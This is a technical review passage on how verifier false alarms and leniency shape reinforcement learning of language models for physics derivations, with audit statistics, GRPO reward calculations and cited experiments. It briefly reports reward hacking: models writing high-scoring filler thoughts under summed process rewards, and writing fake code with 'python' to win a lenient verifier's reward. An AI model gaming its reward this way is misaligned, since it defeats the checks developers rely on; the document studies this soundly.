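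Comparing shortcuts takes more work. An auditor needs about 140 valid derivations for each shortcut to have an 80% chance of telling a false-alarm rate of 5% from one of 15% at the 5% significance level. Covering all eight shortcuts discussed earlier, with four versions of each derivation, would require 4,480 items. Experts spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,300 proofs for QEDBench, and at that pace the physics set would take about 3,400 hours. A more realistic first audit would cover the two or three shortcuts most common in the training problems, with about 50 derivations each.

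Comparing two versions of the same derivation takes less data, because only the pairs with different verdicts count. Suppose that in 12 of 50 pairs the verifier rejects the version without the condition and accepts the version with it, and that it does the reverse in 2. If the extra sentence made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time. That is good evidence if the auditor tests only one shortcut, but testing all eight requires a stricter threshold. Under Holm's method, which Nusrat also uses, the smallest of the eight p-values has to be below about 0.6%, so this result would not qualify.

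Running the verifier eight times on each of 50 derivations still gives only 50 independent cases, but the repeats show whether it rejects the same derivations every time, as the proof verifier of Kong and colleagues seemed to do.

The audit's mix of valid and invalid items will differ from the mix in training, so the share of rejections that are false alarms will differ too. If a verifier rejects 10% of valid derivations and 80% of flawed ones, about 3% of its rejections are false alarms when the policy gets 20% of its derivations right. Once the policy gets 90% right, more than half are. Nusrat makes the same calculation for hospitals, where errors are rare. If 1% of calculations were wrong and the seven weaker models checked each result without its working, at most 9% of their alarms would point to a real error.

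### From single steps to whole derivations

Many verifiers judge steps one at a time. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, build a PRM on the principle that a chain of reasoning is correct only if every step is. As logic this is hard to dispute, but it gives an imperfect verifier a new opportunity for a false alarm at every step. If the false-alarm rate per step is f, the errors are independent and one flag fails the whole derivation, the chance of rejecting a correct derivation with n steps is

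$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

| False-alarm rate per step | 5 steps | 12 steps | 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 26% |
| 2% | 10% | 22% | 45% |
| 5% | 23% | 46% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 72% | 96% |

A verifier that accepts 95% of valid steps therefore rejects 46% of correct 12-step derivations. To reject only 5% of them, it would have to wrongly flag no more than about one valid step in 230. The number of steps also depends on formatting. Jia and colleagues split solutions at blank lines, so the same derivation written in 6 paragraphs instead of 12 would be rejected 26% of the time, assuming the verifier still rejected 5% of valid steps.

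The independence assumption is doubtful. With an average of 5% per step, the rejection rate for 12-step derivations could be anywhere from 5% to 60%. It would be 5% if the verifier flagged every step of a few derivations and no steps in the others, and 60% if it never flagged more than one step in the same derivation. In physics, a verifier is likely to raise *structured false alarms*, which fall on one kind of step instead of being spread at random. For example, if one step in 20 is a truncated series and the verifier flags only those steps, its average is still 5% per step, but it rejects every derivation that truncates a series and accepts all the others. This pattern would not show up in an audit that reported only the average.

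### False alarms outside mathematics

A PRM can reject most correct work without any training on proofs. Jia and colleagues trained a PRM with 4 billion parameters on step labels from the VersaPRM project's MMLU-Pro-CoT, a set of worked answers in 14 subjects including physics, chemistry and law. On a test set of 8,360 examples, the PRM located the first error in 77.1% of the flawed solutions but accepted only 36.4% of the correct ones. If the correct solutions had ten steps each and the PRM's errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of just under 10% per step would produce that acceptance rate.

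The result has no separate figure for physics. The PRM was also trained on the same kind of data it was tested on, so mathematical standards of proof do not obviously explain why it rejected so many correct solutions. Because the data are synthetic, some solutions labeled correct may contain errors, and a different cutoff would have accepted more correct solutions but missed more errors. Still, a developer who looked only at the 77.1% would not have known that the verifier was rejecting nearly two thirds of the correct work.

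MedPhysBench is closer to physics. Its code generates clinical calculations, such as how long a treatment machine must run to deliver a prescribed dose, and a model has to check them as if they were a colleague's work. The model sees either the full worksheet or only the final result. Half of the cases are correct and half contain one planted error, and most models checked 150 of each kind in each format. Nusrat tested 12 models, and the table gives five that show the range.

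| Model | Errors caught, worksheet | False alarms, worksheet | Errors caught, result only | False alarms, result only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 0% | 97% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99% | 2% | 99% | 11% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82% | 5% | 96% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 42% | 92% | 36% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 96% | 67% | 90% | 85% |

Five of the 12 models caught at least 96.7% of the planted errors with at most 4% false alarms in both formats, so a strict checker of physics calculations need not reject valid ones. The weaker models' results show why both rates are needed. Mistral Large 3 caught 90% of the wrong results but also flagged 85% of the right ones. The difference between the two rates, known as Youden's J, is only 5 percentage points, compared with zero for a checker that flags cases at random.

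Six of the other seven models raised more false alarms when they saw only the result. In that format a model has to redo the calculation, and if it makes a mistake, it may reject a correct result. All 71 false alarms that Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and gpt-oss-120b together raised on bare results came with a "corrected" value that was wrong. These false alarms came from calculation errors, not from demanding a proof.

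In one follow-up test, the false alarms were clearly structured. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 11% of correct results overall, but 19 of 20 for one type of treatment calculation, which needs an inverse-square correction for the distance at which the machine's output is specified. Each time, it proposed the value without the correction, which it had also left out of all 20 of its own calculations. Nusrat picked this calculation after seeing models fail on it, so the test doesn't measure how common such blind spots are. It does show how far the false-alarm rate for one kind of step can exceed the average.

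MedPhysBench is limited as evidence about derivations. The tasks are numerical, most of the planted errors are large, and the checkers are general-purpose models with no special training on proofs. Medical physicists had not yet reviewed the items. The checking tasks cover five types of calculation, none of which depends on whether a physicist may truncate a series or exchange two limits.

Graders that check only the final answer also reject correct physics. Ansari and colleagues had physicists examine questions on which a grader had marked every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol wrong. Three benchmarks drawn from public sources, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, had 152 such questions. The physicists blamed the grader for 91 of them and a defective question or reference solution for 57, which leaves 4 real errors by the model. In one case, the model gave a rope's tension as P/(3√6) and the reference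 gave the equal value √6P/18, but the grader gave the model zero points.

The sample contains only rejected answers, so 148 out of 152 is not a false-alarm rate. Calculating one would also require the number of correct answers the graders accepted. PHYBench and PRISM-Physics account for 88 of the 91 grader errors. Both grade by fixed rules, which explains many failures like the rope-tension one. The audit is evidence of unreliable grading, but it shows no sign of excess rigor. It matters here mainly because an auditor might be tempted to skip the physicists and treat a matching final answer as proof that a derivation is valid, when in physics the answer check may itself need an audit.

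### False alarms on proofs

Excess rigor is easier to find among graders of mathematical proofs. Ma and colleagues' best grader, ProofGrader, runs o3 five times with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median score. It scored 10.8% of proofs more than one point above the experts' scores and 12.2% more than one point below. The causes of the low scores included demands for "excessive micro-justifications", which is the complaint a physicist would have, as well as counting single flaws twice and penalizing false starts that the proof later abandoned. Ma and colleagues don't say how much each cause contributed, and a score that is two points too low is not necessarily a rejection.

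Without a reference solution, a verifier may be more prone both to overrate weak proofs and to underrate good ones. When Ma and colleagues removed the reference solution and the marking scheme, the grader overrated weak proofs by 1.7 points on average and scored good proofs 0.8 points lower than it had with them. Many physics derivations have no marking scheme, and a reference solution may use a different method from the derivation being graded.

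QEDBench tested seven models as judges of proofs for 272 university-level problems, with scores from 0 to 1 and a pass mark of 0.9. DeepSeek-V3 had the highest rate of rejecting proofs that the experts had passed, at 12.3%. This is modest by the standard of the compounding table, but strictness again varied by subject. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs 0.14 and 0.15 below the experts, while in another subject DeepSeek-V3 scored them as much as 0.20 above. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute the harshness in complex analysis to contour integrals, where experts accept the standard steps without comment and the models mark a solution down for not writing them out.

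This is the result on proofs that is closest to the physics problem. Contour arguments of this kind justify Wick rotation, and a model that penalizes omissions mathematicians consider normal will probably also penalize those physicists consider normal. But the evidence is limited because the figures are average scores for a whole subject, the explanation is the researchers' own interpretation, and the judges are general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced.

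### Verifiers that accept too much

The same studies give at least as much reason to worry that verifiers are too lenient. In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro passed 38.0% of the flawed proofs and Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8%. Even DeepSeek-V3, which rejected the most valid proofs, passed 39.6% of the flawed ones. A judge picked at random from this group would be more likely to pass a flawed proof than to reject a valid one.

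Many process reward models (PRMs) also tend to accept flawed steps. Jia and colleagues compare many PRMs on ProcessBench, a set of solutions to mathematics problems in which people marked the first error. One PRM, built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, was trained on automatic labels based on whether a step leads to the right answer. On the hardest problems, from a collection called Omni-MATH, it accepted 95.0% of the correct solutions and located the first error in 4.0% of the flawed ones. (The missed-error rate may be somewhat below 96%, because the test also counts flagging the wrong step as a failure.) A verifier like this would accept almost any valid truncation of a series and most of the misapplied ones.

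Other PRMs in the comparison reject many correct solutions and still find few errors. EurusPRM-Stage2 accepted 19.1% of the correct Omni-MATH solutions and located the first error in 23.1% of the flawed ones. A PRM's false-alarm rate can also change with the difficulty of the problem. RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B had a rate of 1% on grade-school problems and 55% on Omni-MATH. An audit based on textbook exercises may therefore underestimate how often a PRM rejects valid steps in the research-level derivations that a developer wants to train on.

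A verifier's false alarms are still a problem even if another verifier misses errors. But such leniency adds to the pressure on developers to make verifiers strict, especially if they believe that missed errors do more harm in training than false alarms.

### The comparison that is missing

Verifiers do reject valid physics. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 42% of correct worksheets, and the code-based checker of Yang, Liu and colleagues also raised some false alarms. There is also good evidence that proof graders sometimes demand more detail than experts do. But none of these measurements tested a proof-trained verifier on shortcuts that physicists had labeled valid. Some proof-trained verifiers probably reject shortcuts too often, given what happens with contour integrals. Any estimate of how often would be a guess, and the best models' near-perfect record on medical physics is a reason not to guess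 too high.

An auditor could settle the question by testing one base model before and after proof training, using the four-version set and ordinary physics derivations that contain no shortcuts. If false alarms rise only on the shortcuts, the model has learned a mathematician's standard of proof. If they rise equally on the shortcuts and the ordinary derivations, proof training has made the verifier stricter in general, and moving the cutoff might be enough to fix it.

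## Calculating what false alarms do to the reward

Even without a measured false-alarm rate for physics shortcuts, we can calculate how high it would have to be before training discouraged them. The answer depends mostly on which correct derivations the verifier rejects. Training slows down but keeps moving in the right direction if the verifier rejects every kind equally often. But if the rejections are concentrated on one method, training can favour a worse method even when the verifier's average error rates are low.

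### Errors at the same rate everywhere

Suppose a verifier gives each derivation a reward of 1 or 0, with a missed-error rate a and a false-alarm rate b that are the same for every method. A method that gives a correct derivation with probability p then earns, on average,

$$E[r] = (1-p)\,a + p\,(1-b) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

The first term is the same for every method, so the ranking depends only on the sign of 1 − a − b. As long as a + b is below 1, the more reliable method earns more. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.4, a method that is right 80% of the time earns 0.50 and one that is right 55% of the time earns 0.375. The gap between them has halved, from 0.25 to 0.125, but the order is the same. At a + b = 1 both methods earn the same, and above 1 the less reliable method earns more. (The factor 1 − a − b is Youden's J.)

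Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. In their simplest model, the policy writes either a correct or a wrong solution to a problem, and the share w of wrong solutions changes as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{1-a-b}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

Here η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except 1 − a − b is positive, so wrong solutions die out if a + b is below 1 and take over if it is above 1. When a + b is below 1, errors change how fast the policy improves but not where it ends up, which explains the paper's title. For example, training takes roughly twice as many steps when 1 − a − b = 0.5.

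To test this, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems, with eight solutions per problem. They flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at random and used no penalty for drifting from the original model. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| Missed-error rate a | False-alarm rate b | 1 − a − b | Problems solved after training |
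|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The boundary falls where the theory predicts. Training with a verifier that wrongly rejected 70% of correct programs still improved the model, while training with one just past the boundary nearly destroyed its performance. The claim about the endpoint is less certain, because all the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when those with noisy verifiers were still behind.

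False alarms did less damage here than the same rate of missed errors, and the equation shows why. When only 12.8% of solutions are correct, σ is about 0.19 if all the verifier's mistakes are false alarms and 0.44 if they are all missed errors. Dividing by the smaller number makes learning more than twice as fast. (This assumes every problem has the average accuracy.) Once 90% of solutions are correct, the order reverses, with σ at 0.44 for false alarms and 0.17 for missed errors. Rad and colleagues link the result in the table to the convergence rates they predict for late in training, but they predict faster convergence for the run with only missed errors. So false alarms probably do more damage as the policy improves, and a developer shouldn't conclude from an early run that they do little damage.

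In the theory, the usual penalty for drifting from the original model makes the policy settle at a compromise between the reward and its starting point. That compromise depends on 1 − a − b, so errors lower the final accuracy even when they are spread evenly. The theory also predicts that when several correct methods earn the same reward, GRPO concentrates on whichever was most common at the start. A standard method could therefore disappear even if there were no false alarms.

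Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, started from the same formula and tried to undo the errors. In their main test on mathematics problems, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, so a correct solution earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. Their "backward" correction replaces each reward r by

$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{1-a-b}$$

An accepted solution then counts as 1.29 and a rejected one as −0.14. Correct solutions average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as with a perfect verifier. The "forward" correction needs only the false-alarm rate, b = 0.2. It multiplies the update by b for an accepted solution and by b − 1 = −0.8 for a rejected one. The multiplier averages 0 for correct solutions and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training works by making wrong solutions rarer.

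GRPO would cancel both corrections if a developer only replaced the rewards with the corrected numbers. It subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which gives the same advantages whether the two possible rewards are 0 and 1 or −0.14 and 1.29. Cai and colleagues therefore skipped this normalization and used the corrected numbers directly in the update.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, most models trained with either correction scored close to those trained on clean rewards. The gains were smaller with a real rule-based checker, whose false-alarm rate Cai and colleagues estimated by sending a tenth of its rejections to a second model on appeal. Accepting the successful appeals and applying the forward correction added between 1.4 and 2.4 points to the average score of the four models tested. Training without a correction also did damage that the formula does not predict.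 On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training on noisy rewards but stayed at 73.9% after training on clean ones.

### When the false-alarm rate depends on the method

Suppose that on some class of problems a standard shortcut gives a correct derivation 80% of the time, and a longer method that avoids the disputed step is correct 55% of the time, because it has more places to go wrong. A proof-trained verifier rejects 40% of the correct shortcut derivations and 5% of the correct long ones, and it never accepts a wrong derivation. The average rewards are

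$$0.80 \times 0.60 = 0.48 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.55 \times 0.95 = 0.52$$

Training therefore favours the worse method. If the policy starts with an even mix of the two and ends up using only the long one, its average reward rises from 0.50 to 0.52 while its accuracy falls from 67.5% to 55%.

The problem doesn't show up in the average error rates either. Over the even mix, the verifier rejects about 26% of correct derivations and accepts no wrong ones, so 1 − a − b is 0.74, which is good by the equal-rate formula.

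The tipping point is the false-alarm rate at which the two methods earn the same. If the shortcut and the long method are correct with probabilities p_S and p_L, and the verifier rejects a share b_L of correct long derivations, it is

$$b^* = 1 - \frac{p_L\,(1-b_L)}{p_S} = 1 - \frac{0.55 \times 0.95}{0.80} \approx 0.35$$

When the false-alarm rate on correct shortcut derivations is above about 35%, training moves the policy away from the shortcut. The threshold is lower when the two methods are closer in accuracy. If the long method were correct 75% of the time, the threshold would be 11%, although switching would then lower accuracy by only five points. If it were correct 30% of the time, the threshold would be 64%. So a modest false-alarm rate can change which method the policy learns to use when the two are similarly accurate, but only a very high rate can move it away from a much more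 accurate method.

Missed errors lower the threshold because they add more reward to the method that is wrong more often, which here is the long one. If the verifier accepts 20% of wrong derivations from either method, the threshold falls from 35% to 28%.

Rates as high as 35% occur for particular kinds of step, as with Claude Sonnet 5.5's blind spot in MedPhysBench. But that blind spot came from a calculation error, and no one knows whether proof-trained verifiers reach the same rate on truncated series or any other shortcut.

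False alarms spread evenly over steps have the opposite effect, because a longer derivation has more steps that can be wrongly rejected. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per step, a 5-step shortcut would earn 0.72 and a 30-step method 0.30. A developer who knows only that a verifier is too strict therefore can't tell whether it will push the policy toward shortcuts or toward longer methods.

These calculations hold the two success rates fixed, but training also makes the policy better at the methods it keeps using. If practice raised the long method's success rate to 80%, the policy would lose a standard technique without losing accuracy. The calculations also assume that the policy can't learn which shortcut derivations will pass, such as those that state when the shortcut is valid.

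Cai and colleagues ran a similar experiment that varied answer formats instead of methods. Their simulated verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers in any format. It rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, such as decimals or answers without the usual box. Because a + b stayed below 1 for both groups of formats, training on either group alone should improve the model according to the equal-rate formula. The original model, a Qwen mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 20.3% on six benchmarks. Uncorrected training lowered this to 17.6%, while training with each of the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

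*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, gives the uncorrected result as 20.4%, perhaps from another version of the paper. Either way, training without a correction produced no gain. The experiment used one small model, and its verifier also missed many errors, so false alarms alone may not explain the result.

The corrections helped even though they treat the false-alarm rate as constant across answers. Cai and colleagues point out that such corrections can't remove all the bias. If the verifier's mistakes are correlated with something the policy controls, such as format, the update contains an extra term that depends on the strength of that correlation. In the physics example, the policy controls whether to truncate the series.

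### A group of eight derivations

An average over many samples doesn't show what happens in a single update. Suppose the policy writes eight derivations for one problem. Four are correct and use the shortcut, two are correct and use the long method, and two are wrong. A perfect verifier gives six rewards of 1 and two of 0, for a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. If the verifier rejects three of the four shortcut derivations, the mean falls to 0.375 and the standard deviation rises to 0.48.

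| Derivations | Advantage with correct verdicts | Advantage with three false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 correct shortcuts that the verifier rejects | +0.58 | −0.77 |
| 1 correct shortcut that it accepts | +0.58 | +1.29 |
| 2 correct long derivations | +0.58 | +1.29 |
| 2 wrong derivations | −1.73 | −0.77 |

The three rejected shortcuts now have the same negative advantage as the wrong derivations, so the update makes them less likely. The advantage of the long derivations more than doubles, and the push against the wrong ones is less than half as strong. The total advantage of the four shortcut derivations falls from +2.31 to −1.03. In this group, one false alarm weakens the push toward the shortcut, two cancel it and three reverse it.

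With a false-alarm rate of 40% and independent errors, the verifier would reject three or more of the four in about 18% of such groups. Errors within a group may well be correlated, since the derivations all answer the same question and often share a disputed step. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between the failures of rule-based answer checkers across eight solutions to one problem, although part of this may be because some problems are harder than others.

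If the verifier rejects all eight derivations, their rewards are identical and the policy learns nothing from the group. It doesn't unlearn the shortcut on that problem, but it also doesn't learn to avoid the wrong derivations. This is most likely on problems where the shortcut is the only method that works. If the shortcut is correct 80% of the time and the verifier rejects 90% of the correct derivations, about half of all groups of eight contain no accepted derivation. At a false-alarm rate of 40%, about 1 group in 200 contains none.

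Missed errors become far more damaging in such a group. Suppose the verifier rejects all six correct derivations and accepts one of the two wrong ones. The accepted one gets an advantage of +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. If the verifier had also accepted the six correct derivations, the missed error's advantage would have been only +0.38. False alarms can therefore multiply the effect of a missed error by seven, and measuring the two rates separately doesn't reveal this.

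### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

With a PRM, the effect of a false alarm also depends on how the training method turns step scores into credit. The traditional rule credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones, often giving less weight to rewards further ahead. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) proposed PURE, which uses the lowest score instead. Every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that score, and every later step receives zero.

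For example, a PRM might give 0.5 to every step of a valid eight-step derivation except the third, which truncates a series and wrongly gets −0.5 instead of 0.5. This false alarm lowers the first step's credit from 4.0 to 3.0 under the sum, and from 0.5 to −0.5 under the minimum. Under the sum, the first three steps each lose 1 and the later steps are unchanged. The truncation step still has a credit of 2.0. Under the minimum, the first three steps all get −0.5, and the five valid steps after the truncation do not raise that credit.

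With the minimum, one false alarm therefore determines the value of the whole derivation, much as it would under a rule that fails a proof for a single flagged step. A second false alarm with the same score adds nothing to the penalty. With the sum, each false alarm lowers the reward by the same amount, but valid steps elsewhere can outweigh it, so a longer derivation can make up for a rejected truncation.

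In practice, PURE uses a softer version of the minimum. It multiplies each step's score by a weight that is larger for lower scores, and a temperature setting controls how much larger. With a temperature near zero, the result is the true minimum. With a temperature of 1, the false alarm in the example lowers the first step's credit from 0.5 to 0.22, so the whole derivation keeps a positive score. A developer who suspects false alarms could raise the temperature, but this would also reduce the penalty for real errors.

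The sum's lower sensitivity to false alarms is not enough reason to choose it. When Cheng and colleagues trained on PRM scores with the sum, training collapsed almost at once, as the model learned to write high-scoring preliminary thoughts without ever solving the problem. With the minimum, the model reached about the same accuracy as training on final answers, in 30% of the training steps. Their best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B also used final-answer rewards for 10% of the training data, which suggests that even a few checks from outside the PRM help. Cheng and colleagues did not measure how the two rules respond to false alarms, so the comparison of their sensitivity above follows only from the formulas.

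### The argument that false alarms only slow learning

Several studies suggest that developers needn't worry much about this. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks. They compared up to 12 language models as verifiers, each marking responses against a list of criteria. Three more expensive models then graded the results. One cheap verifier, Gemma 4 26B, captured 95% of the available improvement on average. Grading 1,000 tasks with it cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three final graders. On the medical tasks, GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the final graders than Grok 4.20 did, but the model trained with it scored 0.37, compared with 0.46 for the model trained with Grok.

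This is good evidence that a verifier can make many mistakes and still train a good model. But the same paper contains failures that average agreement doesn't explain. On the harder medical tasks, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed with the final graders about equally well, with F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 0.76. Training with Gemma clearly improved the model, but training with Qwen3 8B left it below its starting point. Plesner and colleagues say they did not study which errors cause which outcomes. Their reassuring results depend on the errors not favouring one kind of response over another within a group, which an F1 score doesn't guarantee.

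The medical tasks also had about 12 criteria each, so one wrong verdict usually changed only a small part of the reward, whereas a verifier that rejects a derivation over one truncated series removes the entire reward.

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, make the argument in its most general form. They prove it for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N solutions and the verifier picks one that it accepts. Suppose a share p of the solutions is correct. If the verifier misses errors at rate a and raises no false alarms, the chance that it picks a correct solution approaches

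$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,a}$$

as N grows. For p = 0.2 and a = 0.1 this is 71%, and no number of extra samples will raise it. If the verifier instead raises false alarms but misses no errors, the chance approaches 100%, because sooner or later some correct solution gets through. On this view, false alarms cost time, while missed errors permanently limit what the model can achieve.

The proof is sound, but it assumes that all correct solutions to a problem have the same false-alarm rate, and that this rate is below 100%. If the only workable method is a shortcut that the verifier always rejects, no correct solution is ever accepted. The theorem also measures only whether the chosen solution is correct. If the verifier rejects every shortcut derivation and accepts the long ones, best-of-N still selects correct solutions, but none that use the shortcut.

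Best-of-N also leaves the model unchanged, so after it discards a wrongly rejected solution, the next sample is just as likely to use the shortcut. In GRPO, the same rejection can give the derivation a negative advantage, which makes the shortcut rarer in later samples.

Agrawal and colleagues use a standard reinforcement learning formula to show how a wrong step can become very likely when the verifier overrates it. When training includes a penalty of strength λ for drifting from the original model, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each step by e^{r/λ}, where r is the step's reward, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The same formula makes an underrated valid step less likely relative to a correctly rated one. If the verifier scores one valid step 0 and another 1, then at λ = 0.1 the probability of the first relative to the second falls by a factor of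 about 22,000 from its value in the original model.

Their warning about missed errors still applies to many PRMs. In their comparison, one 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted 95% of correct steps but caught only 31% of wrong ones, so false alarms would be a minor concern for anyone training against it. GenPRM-7B, in the same comparison, accepted only 52% of correct steps.

The strongest support for the reassuring view comes from an experiment in which the false alarms were not random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. In one condition, the verifier gave zero reward to every correct answer that used a common LaTeX marker for displayed equations. The models stopped using the marker, then learned normally and ended up about as accurate as models trained with a perfect verifier. Missed errors that the models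 could exploit did much more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write fake code followed by an arbitrary number, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

So false alarms can fall entirely on one kind of answer and still cause only a delay. In this case, though, the models could drop the marker without changing the arithmetic. Gupta and Joshi report that when the rejections cover a whole domain, accuracy levels off below that of a clean run. They also describe a study of the ordinary false alarms of a rule-based mathematics checker. Training ended at 51.8% with the false alarms and at 54.5% when a second model corrected them.

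A physics shortcut resembles the LaTeX marker only if adding a phrase such as "for small g" is enough for the verifier to accept it. Otherwise the policy has to change its method, and in the example above the other method is wrong 45% of the time instead of 20%.

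## Checking whether the model abandons standard methods

When a verifier rejects valid steps, a policy may reword its derivations or give up a method. To find out which, a developer has to compare the methods the policy uses before and after training. In the closest published experiment, which used short factual questions rather than physics, Yue and Vance (2026, *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*) showed that a verifier's verdicts on twelve answers can determine whether a model keeps answering a whole category of questions.

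### How a model stopped naming the capitals of former states

Yue and Vance trained two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to answer trivia questions or say "I don't know". The model received a reward of 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 0.5 for abstaining, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the verifier was more likely than not to accept. Most runs used GRPO for 120 steps on 750 questions, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. They tested the models on about 750 other questions.

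The 814 runs differed mainly in their verifier. Some used an answer key, and others used one of five language models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which were given no reference answer and output a probability that the proposed answer was correct. Yue and Vance also built artificial verifiers by copying a language model's verdicts on the training questions and changing some by hand.

The threshold on that probability determined how strict the verifier was. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5 verifier accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained against it learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold. At their strictest setting, a verifier accepts only 35% of the untrained model's answers. For the Qwen3.5 verifier and Llama, this required a threshold of 0.98, so the verifier rejected "Rome" as the capital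 of the Roman Republic even though it gave that answer a 96% chance of being correct. At a milder setting, called key-matched, a verifier accepts as many answers as the answer key does.

Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states and 65 present-day states in a separate test set. After training against the strict Qwen3.5 verifier, it answered "I don't know" for 98% of the former states, including Yugoslavia and the Ottoman Empire, and for 1% of the present-day ones. The training questions had included the capitals of 17 other former states. Llama had answered 12 correctly, but the verifier had rejected 11 of those answers.

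To test whether these few verdicts caused the loss, Yue and Vance copied the verifier's rejections at the key-matched setting and changed only the verdicts on the twelve correct answers. Llama refused 5% of the former-state capitals it had known when all twelve were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. They trained three models each way, and the refusal rate was at most 13% with the twelve accepted and at least 79% with them rejected. A similar test used a strict Mistral verifier's rejections and varied the number of rejected answers, with two runs per model at each level.

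| Correct training answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals refused by Llama | Former-state capitals refused by Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Four rejections among 750 training questions were enough to make Llama abstain on most questions in the category. The tipping-point calculation would not have predicted this, because a model that knows the answer should gain from abstaining only if the verifier rejects more than half of the correct answers in that category, and here it rejected a third. But the verifier also rejected roughly half of the correct answers to other questions, which already pushed both models toward abstaining. A model can therefore switch to abstaining in a category before the rejection rate there reaches one half, if its policy doesn't treat that category separately from other questions.

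### Random rejections of the same strictness

Strictness alone explains only part of the loss. Yue and Vance also trained models against an answer key that rejected correct answers at random, and compared runs that abstained equally often. At the strictest setting, Llama lost 50% of the former-state capitals with random rejections and 89–98% with four of the language-model verifiers. Qwen2.5 lost 19% with random rejections and 53–82% with those verifiers. At the key-matched setting, Llama lost 4–5% with random rejections, 42% with the Qwen3.5 verifier and 38% with the Mistral verifier. It lost only 3% and 7% with the other two verifiers tested there, and losses in single runs with the Qwen3.5 verifier ranged from 10% to 68%, so the damage at moderate strictness is hard to predict.

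Another comparison used about the same number of rejections but applied them all to other kinds of question. The models then abstained on about two thirds of new questions but refused at most 2% of the questions about capitals of former states.

The trained models' refusal rates were also more extreme than their verifiers' rejection rates. For example, the strict OLMo verifier rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. The Llama models trained against it refused 89% of the time for former states and 5% for present-day ones. So if a verifier wrongly rejects a method 46% of the time, an auditor can't assume that the model will use it 46% less, because the model may keep using it almost as often or nearly abandon it.

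Using several verifiers didn't help. A majority vote of five of them, set to the same strictness, still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. Qwen2.5 refused 85% of the questions about capitals of former states, and Llama refused 95%. The verifiers tend to reject the same correct answers, so voting doesn't correct their errors.

The usual training metrics did not show this. Models trained against strict verifiers refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for random rejections at the same abstention rate. In the twelve-verdict test at the key-matched setting, the models that lost the capitals abstained on 6% of ordinary test questions, and the others abstained on 8%. The two groups' scores differed by less than 3 points out of 100.

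The effect extends beyond capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama models trained against the strict verifiers refused to answer 83% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly with near certainty. The figure was 42% after training with random rejections and 3% after training with the answer key.

### What carries over to physics

The policy can learn to avoid a rejected category only if it can recognize it. When Yue and Vance concentrated rejections on eight types of question, roughly 80% of the effect carried over to new questions of those types. When they rejected a random half of the questions of every type, almost none of it did. As Gupta and Joshi put it, a policy can learn to avoid a systematic error but not a random one. A truncated series should be at least as easy to recognize as a question about a former state, because the policy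 writes the truncation itself.

Most physics training doesn't reward a model for abstaining, so a policy that avoids a rejected shortcut has to try something else. For the anharmonic oscillator, it could diagonalize a large matrix numerically, which takes longer but can be more accurate than perturbation theory. It could also use a variational estimate, which gives only an upper bound on the ground-state energy. The 90% refusal rate is therefore weak evidence of how often a physics model would abandon perturbation theory, or how that would affect its speed and accuracy.

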